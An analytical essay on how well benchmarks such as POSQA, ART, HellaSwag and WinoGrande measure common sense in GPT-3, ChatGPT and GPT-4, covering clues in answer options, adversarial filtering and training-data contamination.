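One of the much larger tests, *POSQA* (Shu, Han and colleagues, 2023), consists entirely of comparison questions. Its 12,000 questions compare the sizes of 92 things, from a proton to the universe. Half are yes-or-no questions, such as whether A is bigger than B, and the other half ask which of the two is bigger or smaller. Random guessing scores 50% on both halves.

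| Model | Yes/no questions | "Which is bigger or smaller?" |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XL (3 billion parameters) | 58% | 72% |
| GPT-3 Davinci (175 billion parameters) | 52% | 69% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 69% | 73% |

On the yes/no questions, GPT-3 Davinci scored close to chance, and its successor scored 17 points higher. On the "which" questions the gain was only 4 points, although both sets of questions require the same knowledge of sizes. Each set has 6,000 questions, so the 4-point gain is probably more than noise, but it is small.

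A second measure, called macro-F1, helps explain the discrepancy. It gives a separate score to each possible answer and then averages them. The score for "no" is

F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of questions on which "no" was right and the model gave it, FP is the number on which the model wrongly gave "no", and FN is the number on which it should have given "no" but didn't. Suppose a model answers "no" to all 6,000 yes/no questions, half of which have the answer "yes". Its F1 is 6,000/9,000, or 0.67, for "no" and 0 for "yes", so its macro-F1 is 0.33.

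GPT-3 Davinci's accuracy of 52% and macro-F1 of 0.38 on these questions imply that it gave the same answer to more than 95% of them, provided that every reply counted as either a yes or a no. A model that almost always gives the same answer will score about 50% however much it knows about sizes. Shu and colleagues also noticed that GPT-3 Davinci tended to begin with the wrong answer and then explain the question correctly. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI had tuned for dialogue, didn't do this. Its macro-F1 was 0.69, the same as its accuracy, so it favoured one answer less heavily.

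Much of the 17-point gain therefore probably came from a change in how the model answered. The gain was real for users, who care whether the first word of a reply is right. But the 4-point gain on the "which" questions is a better estimate of how much more the newer model knew about sizes, because GPT-3 Davinci didn't have that habit on those questions.

These figures leave out the first part of the improvement. The "GPT-3 Davinci" in the test was a different model from the one Lacker used in 2020. Shu and colleagues describe it as InstructGPT but don't give the exact version. If InstructGPT's extra training improved its answers to comparison questions, the 69% already includes that improvement.

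The remaining errors don't all reflect a lack of common sense, either. Four people answered a sample of 100 questions and averaged 88% without looking anything up, and 86% when they could search online. ChatGPT scored 77% on the same sample. POSQA partly tests scientific knowledge, since few adults need to know the relative sizes of things on the scale of a proton.

Shu and colleagues also stated the sizes of both objects before each question. With the correct sizes, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 90% on both kinds of question. When they swapped the two sizes, its score fell to 38% on the yes/no questions and 29% on the others, far below what guessing would score. The model was evidently following the sizes in the prompt, even when they contradicted the answer it would otherwise have given.

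They take this as a sign that the models' grasp of the world isn't robust. But a person who reads that a mouse is three metres long and an elephant ten centimetres might reasonably accept the premise and answer that the mouse is bigger. Nothing in the prompt indicated whether to trust the sizes. The drop matters for anyone who relies on a model to catch false statements, but it could also occur in a model that had learned the true sizes.

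Another prompt from Shu and colleagues does give evidence about what the models knew. They had GPT-3 write one sentence about the size of each object and put those sentences before the question. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score rose from 69% to 85% on the yes/no questions and from 73% to 83% on the others. So GPT-3 could already produce useful information about sizes that neither model used reliably when answering immediately.

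### Other everyday relations

Size is only one part of common sense, and the gains elsewhere may have been larger. In *On Reality and the Limits of Language Data*, Collier, Liu and Shareghi (2022) introduced a test called ART, for which they wrote 320 yes/no questions, 20 on each of 16 kinds of relation. They asked, for example, whether coal is shinier than aluminium foil, whether a credit card can be contained in a wool fibre, and whether Napoleon had a mouth. They searched the web and dropped any question that already appeared online with its answer in nearly the same form. Sixty-one people with at least a master's degree also took the test.

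| | All 320 questions | Order of size (20) | Order of intensity (20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 160 | 10 | 10 |
| Ada (350 million parameters) | 168 | 10 | 10 |
| Babbage (1.3 billion) | 169 | 9 | 12 |
| Curie (6.7 billion) | 177 | 10 | 10 |
| text-davinci-002 (175 billion) | 221 | 11 | 12 |
| code-davinci-002 (175 billion) | 238 | 13 | 16 |
| ChatGPT | 250 | 13 | 19 |
| Average person | 260.5 | 18.8 | 18.7 |

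The three small GPT-3 models barely beat guessing. ChatGPT came within 11 questions of the average person, well within the range of 231 to 285 that covers 95% of people. It got 29 more questions right than text-davinci-002, or 9% of the test. On questions of intensity, such as the one about coal, scores rose from about chance to the human average.

On the toaster-style questions, which ask about size, ChatGPT got only 13 of 20 right. Coin tosses would do at least as well about 13% of the time. When Collier and colleagues began each question with "In terms of order of size", ChatGPT scored 16, which coin tosses would match or beat less than 1% of the time. The same kind of addition lowered its score on intensity from 19 to 17. With 20 questions per relation, differences of two or three may be chance.

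The comparison between models isn't quite even. Collier and colleagues prompted code-davinci-002 to reason step by step before answering, but for the GPT-3 models, including text-davinci-002, they just compared the probabilities given to "Yes" and "No". Text-davinci-002's lower score may therefore partly reflect the way they asked. They also didn't test the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Curie is much smaller than text-davinci-002, so it's unclear how much of the 44-question gap between the two came from size and how much from further training.

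A 2023 test of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 instead asked questions with no correct answer. *Does GPT-4 have common sense?*, a post on the neuroscience blog xcorr, used 1,000 sets of three everyday objects from which many people had picked the odd one out. In a set with a skateboard, a burrito and a chihuahua, a person could defend any of the three choices. But people tend to agree, so the test counts how often a model makes the most popular choice. A random guess would match that choice 33% of the time, and the highest score a model could expect is about 92%, because the most popular choice is uncertain in some sets.

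GPT-3.5 scored 55% and GPT-4 scored 63%. The gap understates the improvement, since GPT-3.5 mostly refused the task at first and rarely chose the first object. It reached 55% only after the blogger gave it each set in three different orders and took a majority vote, while GPT-4 got a single attempt. In a smaller trial, voting raised GPT-4's score by about 6 points.

GPT-4 was still far from matching people. Given an anchor, a banana peel and a recorder, it picked the anchor as the odd one out because it is heavy, while most people picked the banana peel, the only one that isn't manufactured. This is more a difference in taste than a mistake, and the people had seen pictures while the models saw only words. The test measures how similarly to people a model sorts objects, so a model could do poorly on it while answering every question about weight correctly.

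### Scores on two standard benchmarks

Only the developers' own benchmark scores cover the whole range from the 2020 version of GPT-3 to GPT-4. In HellaSwag, a model chooses the most sensible of four endings for a description, often of an everyday activity. WinoGrande is a large collection of sentences modelled on Winograd schemas, each with two possible answers. The scores below come from OpenAI's GPT-3 paper and GPT-4 technical report, and from Google's PaLM paper.

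| Model | Scores published | HellaSwag | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | | 25% | 50% |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 79.3% | 77.7% |
| PaLM | April 2022 | 83.8% | 85.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2023 | 85.5% | 81.6% |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 95.3% | 87.5% |

These are all few-shot scores, but the number of worked examples varied. OpenAI gave GPT-3 20 examples for HellaSwag and 50 for WinoGrande, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 got 10 for HellaSwag and 5 for WinoGrande. Differences of a point or two therefore mean little. Both benchmarks also have flaws as tests of common sense, and some of their questions may have been in the training data.

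At face value, the scores improved only modestly from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5, by 6 points on HellaSwag and 4 on WinoGrande. Although GPT-3 answered that a pencil was heavier than a toaster, it already chose the right ending for nearly four in five HellaSwag items, so it had less room to improve than its reputation suggests. These multiple-choice scores also don't measure whether a model answers a plain question directly, which is what most people noticed about ChatGPT.

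### When the gains came

The tests have different floors and ceilings, so equal gains in points aren't equally impressive. The next table puts the scores on a common scale, where 0% is random guessing and 100% is human performance. Humans score about 96% on HellaSwag and 94% on WinoGrande. For the odd-one-out test, 100% is instead the highest score a model could expect. The table omits the critics' list because nobody knows what random guessing or an ordinary person would score on it.

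| Test | Before ChatGPT | ChatGPT or GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ART, all questions | 61% (text-davinci-002) | 90% | not tested |
| ART, order of size | 11% (text-davinci-002) | 34% | not tested |
| POSQA, yes/no | 5% (GPT-3 Davinci) | 50% | not tested |
| POSQA, "which" | 50% (GPT-3 Davinci) | 61% | not tested |
| Odd one out | not tested | 37% | 51% |
| HellaSwag | 77% (GPT-3, 2020) | 86% | nearly 100% |
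| WinoGrande | 63% (GPT-3, 2020) | 72% | 85% |

Every row shows an improvement, but when most of it happened varies by row. On ART, text-davinci-002 had closed more than half the gap to human performance by early 2022, and ChatGPT closed most of the rest. On WinoGrande, PaLM beat GPT-3.5 seven months before ChatGPT came out. On HellaSwag, the biggest step was from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, after ChatGPT had already impressed the public.

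Apart from the odd-one-out test, ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 were furthest from human performance on questions that compared sizes. GPT-3.5 Turbo still got more than a quarter of POSQA's questions wrong in early 2023, so people who asked ChatGPT about a few familiar objects and got good answers were seeing its best performance.

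## Did the tests give away their answers?

HellaSwag and WinoGrande are multiple-choice tests. A high score is evidence of common sense only if a model needs common sense to find the right option. Sometimes it doesn't, because the wrong options differ from the right one in ways that have nothing to do with the question.

### Clues in the options

People who build multiple-choice tests usually start with a right answer and then produce wrong ones. In HellaSwag, the right endings come from video captions and how-to articles, while the original GPT, an early OpenAI language model, generated the wrong ones. For other tests, crowd workers make up answers. Either way, right and wrong options can differ in style, length or vocabulary.

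In an invented item, the question is "A man cracks two eggs into a hot frying pan. He", and a model has to choose the most sensible ending:

- waits for the whites to set and slides the eggs onto a plate.
- is then the pan and the eggs of the pan.
- does not cook.
- waves to the crowd and dives into the pool.

A reader who covers up the question can still reject the second ending, which is barely English. "Does not cook" also looks suspicious, because it is so short and adding "not" is an easy way to make a wrong answer. The other two endings are sensible, so the reader has to guess between them. On a test made up of such items, someone who never saw the questions would score 50%, compared with 25% for guessing at random among all four endings.

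The question can also contain a clue. The ending about the plate repeats the word "eggs" from the question, while the one about the pool repeats no important word. A program could choose between them by matching words, without knowing anything about cooking.

Researchers look for clues with an answer-only baseline, the score a model gets when it is given the answer options but not the question. If the options contain no clues, this score should be close to chance. The check would catch the broken grammar but not the repeated "eggs", since a program can't match words with a question it doesn't have. A low answer-only score therefore doesn't prove that a test is free of shortcuts.

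### Filtering out the easy items

Researchers knew about these clues well before 2022. *SWAG* (2018), a collection of 113,000 questions about what happens next in a scene, introduced adversarial filtering, which uses models to find items with clues and remove or replace them. *HellaSwag* (2019) used the same method to build a harder successor. Each round of filtering splits the questions at random into two parts. A model learns from one part to tell real endings from machine-written ones, and the filter replaces the wrong endings that this model easily detects in the other part. After the last round, people remove any machine-written endings that seem realistic. When HellaSwag came out, people scored about 95% on it and the best models less than 50%.

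*WinoGrande* (2019) applied a related filter, AfLite, to about 44,000 problems that crowd workers had written in the style of Winograd schemas. As *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (2020) explains, RoBERTa first turns each problem into a list of numbers. Many simple linear classifiers, each using a different random subset of the problems, then learn to solve them from those numbers. The filter discards problems that more than 75% of the classifiers solve, starting with the easiest, and repeats the process on the rest. The filter left 12,282 problems, about 28% of the original set.

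A linear classifier is too simple to reason about a situation, so a problem that most of AfLite's classifiers solve probably contains a clue to the answer. But the classifiers' inputs are numbers produced by RoBERTa, which may already encode some knowledge about the world. AfLite can therefore also remove problems that RoBERTa solves legitimately, which makes the test harder but no fairer.

### Why pairs of sentences weren't enough

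Each Winograd schema comes in two versions with opposite answers, as a defence against shortcuts. Even so, some programs came close to human performance on the original schemas before WinoGrande, and WinoGrande's developers didn't believe any of them could reason with common sense.

Pairing the sentences does not always prevent a program from answering by word association. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), by Kocijan and colleagues, gives the example of advanced rock climbing, which people associate more with being strong than being weak. An invented schema might read, "Ann chose the advanced climbing course and Beth chose the beginners' course because she was strong." Here "she" is Ann, but replacing "strong" with "weak" changes the answer to Beth. A program can get both versions right by linking "strong" with "advanced" and "weak" with "beginners'".

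The original collection has 273 sentences. Trichelair and colleagues judged in 2019 that association could solve 37 of them, according to *Back to Square One* (2021), by Elazar and colleagues, who also report results with those 37 left out. A program that solved all 37 by association and guessed on the other 236 would score

(37 + 236/2) / 273 ≈ 57%

That is only 7 points better than guessing on every question, so the associations that people noticed can't explain near-human scores. Models may have used subtler associations that people missed.

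AfLite also weakened the original defence, which was to test sentences in pairs. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* points out that AfLite often removed one sentence of a pair and kept the other. A program that gives the same answer to both versions gets one of them wrong, but that error doesn't lower its score if the test includes only the version it gets right.

### Gopher without the questions

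In *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Li and colleagues (2021) measured how much of a large model's score could come from the answer options alone. They tested Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, and five smaller models trained on the same data, the smallest with 44 million parameters. None had extra training on the benchmarks.

Besides HellaSwag and WinoGrande, they used PIQA, which asks which of two methods would achieve a practical goal, and Social IQa, which asks about people's feelings and motives and offers three answers. They scored each option by the average log probability of its tokens:

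s(answer | question) = (1/n) × [log P(t₁ | question) + log P(t₂ | question, t₁) + … + log P(tₙ | question, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)]

where n is the number of tokens in the answer. The model's choice is the option with the highest score. Dividing by n keeps long answers from losing merely because they multiply more probabilities together. For the answer-only baseline, Hoffmann and colleagues used the same formula without the question.

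| Benchmark | Random guessing | Answer-only, smallest model | Answer-only, Gopher | With question, smallest model | With question, Gopher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 25% | 25.8% | 57.0% | 28.0% | 79.1% |
| PIQA | 50% | 60.2% | 73.2% | 62.6% | 80.5% |
| WinoGrande | 50% | 48.5% | 50.8% | 51.3% | 71.1% |
| Social IQa | 33% | 35.5% | 36.3% | 42.0% | 50.2% |

Gopher picked the right HellaSwag ending 57% of the time without seeing the start of the story. On PIQA, it scored 73% without seeing the goal and 80.5% with it. Comparing 80.5% with the 50% expected from guessing would therefore greatly overstate the model's common sense.

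The HellaSwag row also shows why the effect of filtering didn't last. The smallest model scored close to chance when given only the endings, as the filter's designers intended. Each larger model did better than the one before it, presumably because it detected differences between real and machine-written endings that the filter's models had missed. WinoGrande's developers had anticipated this problem and argued that benchmarks need to evolve along with the models.

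On WinoGrande and Social IQa, Gopher's answer-only scores were near chance. The WinoGrande result is more impressive because Hoffmann and colleagues gave the model everything from the pronoun onwards. In a sentence about someone getting lost, it had to choose between "GPS got turned off" and "map got turned off", which many people could do without seeing the rest of the sentence. But across the whole benchmark, Gopher got only 51% this way, so clues in the options can't account for the 71% it scored on full sentences.

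Hoffmann and colleagues warned that higher scores from larger models don't necessarily mean better common sense, because on HellaSwag and PIQA the larger models were also better at guessing the answer without seeing the question. They recommended looking at how much seeing the question raised a model's score. That gain was larger for Gopher than for the smallest model on all four benchmarks, rising from 2 points to 22 on HellaSwag, from 3 to 20 on WinoGrande, from 6 to 14 on Social IQa and from 2 to 7 on PIQA.

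The gap may even understate this, because a model that already gets most items right without the question has fewer left to gain. Another measure is the share of answer-only errors that disappear, on balance, when the model sees the question:

share of errors removed = (full score − answer-only score) / (100% − answer-only score)

| Benchmark | Smallest model | Model with about 1.3 billion parameters | Gopher |
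|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 3% | 24% | 51% |
| PIQA | 6% | 19% | 27% |
| WinoGrande | 5% | 17% | 41% |
| Social IQa | 10% | 17% | 22% |

Including the start of a HellaSwag story halved Gopher's errors but barely helped the smallest model. Clues in the endings can't explain this difference, because both models were given the same endings with and without the start of the story. Gopher could still have matched words rather than reasoned about the story.

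A tester can also correct for clues when scoring each item. Hoffmann and colleagues describe a measure called pointwise mutual information, which divides an answer's probability given the question by its probability without the question and takes the logarithm:

PMI = log [ P(answer | question) / P(answer) ]

When options are scored by PMI, one no longer wins merely because it is well written. In the invented item, the ending about the pool is an ordinary sentence, so its probability may be fairly high when the model sees no question. The frying pan in the question makes that ending much less likely, so its PMI is low. The ending about the plate has a high PMI because the question makes it more likely.

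Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a straight line to the models' scores against the logarithm of their size. On WinoGrande, the line reaches the human level of 94% only at more than 2,000 trillion parameters, and they doubted that larger models would match people soon. The line gives about 73% at PaLM's 540 billion parameters, but PaLM scored 85% in April 2022. Worked examples in the prompt explain some of this difference, since adding 64 of them raised Gopher's score from 71% to 75%. Clues in the answer options probably don't explain the rest, because Gopher, which is about half PaLM's size, gained almost nothing from them on WinoGrande.

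### When a model can do without part of the question

Training on a benchmark gives a model more opportunity to learn the benchmark's quirks. In *Shortcutted Commonsense*, Branco and colleagues (2021) trained RoBERTa-Large on four benchmarks, then repeated the training with parts of each item missing. On PIQA, the model scored 79.5% with the full item and 73.5% with only the two solutions. On CommonsenseQA, it scored 73.8% with the question and 21.8% without it, barely above the 20% expected from guessing among five options. A model could therefore do well on everyday questions even when the options alone revealed almost nothing about the answer.

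Branco and colleagues also used a cleaned version of the argument benchmark where BERT had relied on words such as "not". Each item has a claim, a reason and two statements, and the model must pick the statement that connects the reason to the claim. After the cleaning, BERT no longer beat guessing when part of the item was missing. But RoBERTa-Large scored 78.5% without the reason and 83.1% with it. Branco and colleagues took this as a strong sign of shortcuts, but they searched for telltale words and found none that could explain the score.

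Their own example suggests that models may instead be using common sense to solve an easier problem than the test's designers had in mind. The claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the two statements to choose from are that other search engines redirect to Google and that they don't. Even without seeing the reason given for the claim, a person would choose the second statement because it supports the claim, which takes some everyday reasoning.

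The same is true of any wrong option that is absurd by itself. If a test offered drying a wet phone in a hot oven as a solution, a model could reject it without knowing the goal, but it would need to know something about phones and ovens. Branco and colleagues say that PIQA's wrong solutions aren't blatantly nonsensical, but they don't report a count. An answer-only score therefore reflects both knowledge about the options and clues from their wording, so it sets an upper limit on how much the wording contributed.

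### What auditors found in HellaSwag

Davis surveyed more than a hundred text-based common-sense benchmarks in 2023 and found widespread quality problems. The same year, the blogger Edwin Chen checked 300 HellaSwag items and estimated that 36% contained errors. Chizhov, Nee and colleagues cite both in *What the HellaSwag?* (2025), and used Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Sonnet to examine all 10,042 questions in the public version of HellaSwag.

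| Problem | Questions where the right ending has it | Questions where at least one wrong ending has it |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsense | 1.5% | 84.5% |
| Bad grammar | 6.1% | 39.4% |

Each question has three wrong endings and one right one, so more questions would have a flawed wrong ending than a flawed right one even if every ending were equally likely to be flawed. But in that case, about 4% of questions would contain a nonsensical wrong ending and about 17% an ungrammatical one. A model could raise its score substantially just by avoiding badly written text.

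Claude rated only 4.9% of the questions as high quality. It judged another ending to be just as good as the official one in 21% of them, and it disagreed with the official answer in about 4%. These figures are rough because they depend on one model's judgement. Chizhov and colleagues also told Claude which ending was officially right, which may have led it to rate the others lower.

In another 4% of questions, Claude judged that none of the endings made sense. The 32-billion-parameter models Qwen 2.5 and OLMo 2 still picked the official answer for 70% to 83% of these, depending on the model and the scoring method. If Claude was right about the endings, common sense can't be the main reason. The models must have picked the ending that was better written than the others, or been trained on the answers.

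Chizhov and colleagues then ran ten models with and without the question. On average, the models made the same choice 68% of the time, and the researchers concluded that the question text wasn't decisive in those cases. All ten models chose the correct ending for the same 18% of questions without seeing the question text. Ten independent random guessers would all be right on about one question in a million, so these endings clearly contain clues that many models can use.

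The 68% figure is weaker evidence than it seems. A model that answered 65% of items correctly without seeing the question, and all of them correctly with it, would make the same choice on 65% of items despite using the question perfectly. The changed choices are more informative. For Qwen 2.5 32B, scored by log probability, seeing the question turned a wrong answer into a right one on 24% of items and a right answer into a wrong one on 2%. Seeing the question corrected about six in ten of the errors Qwen made without it.

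The researchers also published GoldenSwag, a subset of 1,525 HellaSwag questions, about 15% of the original set. They removed questions with bad grammar, nonsense or several good answers, and those whose endings differed too much in length. They also removed every question that at least seven of the ten models had answered correctly from the answer choices alone. On the remaining questions, the smaller models scored lower than on HellaSwag and the larger ones scored higher.

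When given the answer choices without the questions, the smaller models scored below chance on GoldenSwag. The filtering partly explains this, because Chizhov and colleagues used the same models to decide which questions to drop. It also partly explains the larger models' improvement, since it removed questions with wrong or debatable answers. Still, if the larger models had relied mostly on clues to answer HellaSwag, removing so many clues should have lowered their scores too.

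### Do the scores predict anything else?

If a benchmark measures common sense, models that do well on it should also do well on other tasks that require common sense. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Gevers and Daelemans, 2026) tested this with 23 models from six families. It used the same four benchmarks as Hoffmann and colleagues, a reworked version of each, and eight other tasks, such as detecting sarcasm and understanding indirect requests.

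The common-sense benchmarks were most useful for predicting performance on two of the eight tasks. One is about characters who believe something false, and the other, TRIP, requires tracking the physical effects of actions. Gevers and Daelemans used five families of models to predict accuracy in the sixth. They measured success with R², where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than predicting the average for every model. R² was −0.28 for false beliefs and 0.04 for TRIP when they used only model size and scores on tests unrelated to common sense. Adding the common-sense benchmarks raised it to 0.48 and 0.45.

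Elsewhere the benchmarks did little or gave inconsistent results. Across all the comparisons, a model's rank on a benchmark differed from its rank on another task by six places on average. If the two rankings of 23 models had been random, the average difference would have been

(23² − 1) / (3 × 23) ≈ 7.7 places

Some of the tasks had few questions (one had only 31), so measurement error accounts for part of the mismatch. The tasks also cover more than what people usually call common sense, and a model could correctly answer that toasters are heavier than pencils and still get questions about sarcasm wrong.

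Cleaning the benchmarks didn't make them better predictors. GoldenSwag ranked the models in much the same order as HellaSwag. Only the paraphrased version of WinoGrande changed the order noticeably, and it predicted performance on false beliefs less well than the original did. Clues can therefore inflate scores without changing the ranking much. This is somewhat reassuring for comparisons between older and newer models, although Gevers and Daelemans tested neither GPT-3 nor ChatGPT.

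### Clues and the answers people saw

Clues in the options raised the scores of pre-2022 models too. GPT-3 scored 79% on HellaSwag in 2020, almost the same as Gopher, and probably got much of that score from the endings alone. This may be why its benchmark results looked so much better than its answers to Lacker's questions. On a scale from random guessing (0%) to human performance (100%), GPT-3 was at 77% and GPT-3.5 at 86%. Moving the zero point to Gopher's answer-only score of 57% lowers GPT-3 to 58% and GPT-3.5 to 74%.

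On this scale the gain is 16 points instead of 9. The calculation assumes that both models would have matched Gopher's score without seeing the questions. GPT-3.5 may have been better than GPT-3 at exploiting clues, in which case the gain would be smaller. Clues can make progress look larger than it was, but they can also hide it by giving the older model a high score to begin with.

Clues in the answer options are a poor explanation for the better answers people got in conversation. When someone asked ChatGPT how to get a wide table through a doorway, it had no options to choose from and had to produce an answer itself. The same is true of the stories that Marcus and Davis gave to GPT-3, where a model could fail in any number of ways. In ART, the test of 320 everyday yes-or-no questions, the options were the same every time, so their wording could not favour the right one. ChatGPT still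 did better than text-davinci-002, though differences in prompting may account for some of its lead.

Comparison questions are a partial exception, because they name both candidates. A model asked whether an elephant or a mouse is heavier could choose the elephant because "elephant" often appears near "heavy". An answer-only baseline can't detect this, and removing badly written options wouldn't prevent it. A tester would have to choose pairs in which the association favors the wrong answer, such as a large object that weighs less than a small one.

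## Had the models already seen the test questions?

A test with no clues in its answer options can still overstate a model's common sense if the model trained on the questions. Developers collect training text from the web, where people post benchmarks, quote them in papers and write about earlier models' mistakes. A model that has seen a question may recall the answer instead of working it out.

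Contamination comes in several forms. The table shows what a model might have trained on before a tester asks it, for example, whether a toaster or a pencil is heavier.

| What the training text contains | Invented example |
|---|---|
| The question alone | A forum post asks "Which is heavier, a toaster or a pencil?" and nobody replies |
| The question with its answer | The same post has the reply "A toaster" |
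| A paraphrase | "You'd notice a toaster in your backpack sooner than a pencil, because it weighs more" |
| Many examples of the same task | A quiz site has thousands of questions about which of two things is heavier, but none about toasters |

The unanswered post only makes the question's wording familiar, whereas a model could recite the answer from the reply. The remark about the backpack supplies the fact, but the model still has to connect it to the question. A model can learn from the quiz site what kind of answer such questions need, but it has to learn about toasters elsewhere. Lacker's transcript pairs the question with GPT-3's wrong answer, so a model that had memorised it word for word would name the pencil.

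### Matching sequences of words

The usual check is to search the training data for sequences of words from the test. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, OpenAI flagged a test item if any 13 consecutive words in it also appeared in the training data. An item shorter than 13 words had to match as a whole. OpenAI then compared GPT-3's score on the full benchmark with its score on the unflagged, or clean, items:

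S(all) − S(clean) = f × [S(flagged) − S(clean)]

Here S is the score on each group of items and f is the share of items OpenAI flagged. If the clean items are as hard as the rest, the left-hand side is the number of points contamination added. This number can be small even when f is large.

OpenAI meant to delete the overlapping text before training, but a bug left some of it in place, and retraining GPT-3 would have cost too much. The check flagged 29% of PIQA, the benchmark about practical goals, and GPT-3 scored 3 points lower on the clean items than on the full benchmark. By the formula, it scored about 10 points higher on flagged items than on clean ones. PIQA's test questions came out after OpenAI had collected its training data, but the crowd workers who wrote them had copied from web pages already in that data.

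OpenAI suspected that the difference arose because the copied items were easier, not because the model had memorised them, although it said it couldn't prove this. Its reason was that a model 25 times smaller, with much less capacity to memorise, showed a similar drop.

For the original Winograd schemas, the check flagged 45% of the items, and GPT-3's score on the clean ones was 2.6% lower. OpenAI looked through the matches by hand and found 132 schemas in the training data, though in a different format from the test. So GPT-3 had trained on many of these questions, apparently with little benefit. The clean items might be easier, which would hide the effect of memorization, but OpenAI thought this unlikely because scores barely changed on so many benchmarks.

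These findings concern the older model. If contamination raised GPT-3's scores in 2020, it made the later improvement look smaller.

A shared sequence of words doesn't mean a model has seen the answer. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), Google researchers ran a similar check for FLAN, an early instruction-tuned model. They found some overlap in 942 of 1,838 PIQA items, but both the goal and the solution overlapped in only 93.

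*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its model of that name, measures how much of each item overlaps. It counts the tokens that lie in matching runs of more than ten tokens, and allows up to four mismatches in a run. Of the benchmarks that Meta checked, only HellaSwag and the humanities part of MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, appeared to have gained from contamination. The HellaSwag results for two sizes of the model were:

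| Share of the question found in the training data | Questions | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | Llama 2, 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20% | 7,391 | 70.5% | 80.0% |
| 20% or more | 2,651 | 81.3% | 89.5% |
| 80% or more (also counted in the row above) | 848 | 83.7% | 92.2% |

The 70-billion-parameter model scored 82.5% overall, so contamination added at most about 2.5 points if the questions in the first row are as hard as the others. Meta concluded that the larger model had benefited more, as one would expect from memorisation, but whether it did depends on the measure. From the first row to the second, the smaller model's score rose more (10.8 points, against 9.5 for the larger model), but the larger model's error rate fell more (48%, against 37%). The overlapping questions may just be easier, as OpenAI suspected for PIQA.

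*An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) checked Meta's result independently. It flagged 8.3% of HellaSwag, almost the same share as the 848 questions in the table's last row, and found that the larger model did 6 to 7 points better on flagged questions. Meta's results show a larger gap of 10.6 points between those 848 questions and the rest. The report describes its finding as close to Meta's because it gives Meta's figure as 7.4 points, but 7.42 is a test statistic in Meta's results.

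OpenAI checked GPT-4's training data for test questions by removing all spaces and symbols and searching for three random 50-character snippets from each question. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) estimates that about 0.9% of WinoGrande was in the training data, based on a sample of 1,000 items. On HellaSwag, GPT-4 scored 95.3% on questions that had never been public and 95.6% on public questions that OpenAI had deliberately kept out of training, so neither score can have come from recalling those questions.

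OpenAI also found that parts of BIG-bench, a large collection of tests written by many researchers, had been "inadvertently mixed into the training set", and it left BIG-bench out of its results. The report gives no contamination figures for GPT-3.5, the model closest to ChatGPT.

Flagged questions can also be harder than the others. On the multiple-choice part of the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, GPT-4 answered 64% of the flagged questions correctly and 84% of the rest. A difference in accuracy between flagged and clean questions may therefore not be an effect of memory.

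Word matching has a more basic weakness: it misses paraphrases. The toaster question has only eight words, so the GPT-3 rule would count only a match of the whole question. It would miss a page that asked about "a pencil or a toaster", or a quiz site about other objects. Outsiders also can't search training data that a company keeps secret.

### Asking for the missing option

Even when a company keeps its training data secret, researchers can check whether its model has seen a benchmark by asking it to fill in missing text from a question. *Investigating Data Contamination in Modern Benchmarks for Large Language Models* (Deng et al., 2023) describes a test that hides one wrong option of a multiple-choice question, tells the model which option is right and asks it to write the missing one. A model that reproduces the missing option exactly has probably seen the question before. The test hides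 a wrong option because a capable model could work out the right one. It also excludes questions whose options are very similar or as simple as yes and no, since these are easier to guess.

| Benchmark | ChatGPT, exact matches | GPT-4, exact matches |
|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 0% | 0% |
| HellaSwag | 0% | 2% |
| WinoGrande | 9% | 12% |
| MMLU | 52% | 57% |

The MMLU results strongly suggest that both models had trained on copies of that benchmark, but the results on the common-sense benchmarks don't strongly suggest the same about them. A model could produce even the WinoGrande matches without having seen the questions, because both candidates normally appear in the sentence. If the sentence mentions a trophy and a suitcase, and the model is told that the trophy is the right answer, it can guess that the missing option is the suitcase.

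A score of zero doesn't prove that a model hadn't seen any of the test material, though. The model may have learned from a question without being able to recite it, or trained on a page that gave only the right answer. For example, a model that had trained on the how-to article behind a HellaSwag question might recognise the right ending, but the article couldn't help it produce a wrong one, because another language model wrote the wrong endings.

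Checks for contamination can also overstate it. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) used several methods to check 513 MMLU questions and six newer models. A web search flagged 13.8% of the questions, while asking the models to guess hidden options and words flagged 72.5% on average. They took the higher figure as a sign that the models had memorised most of the questions. But they counted a model as contaminated if it supplied a single missing word from the question, which a good language model can often do from context.

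### Old datasets and new ones

A model can't have trained on a dataset that didn't exist when its developers collected their data. Li and Flanigan (2024), in *Task Contamination*, used this fact to look for a broader kind of contamination. They tested 12 models on datasets released before and after each model's training data was collected, and measured how often a model beat a baseline that always gives the most common answer. The models beat it significantly more often on the older datasets. On newer datasets where the researchers found no other sign of contamination, the models rarely did significantly better than the baseline.

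A model can benefit from examples of a task in its training data even if it has never seen the particular test questions. Researchers call this task contamination, and it means that a result reported as zero-shot isn't really zero-shot. OpenAI raised the same issue in 2020, when it wrote that GPT-3 might be learning a new task from the examples in a prompt or merely recognising one from its training.

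Comparing dates can catch contamination that every other method misses, but it also picks up anything else that changed over time. Li and Flanigan acknowledge this. They removed tasks known to be hard for language models, and found no relation between a dataset's age and the scores of models trained specifically for it. But for text-davinci-002 and its successors, only four datasets were new enough to count. One is about wills and another is about statements from the US central bank, so poor results on the four are weak evidence about everyday knowledge.

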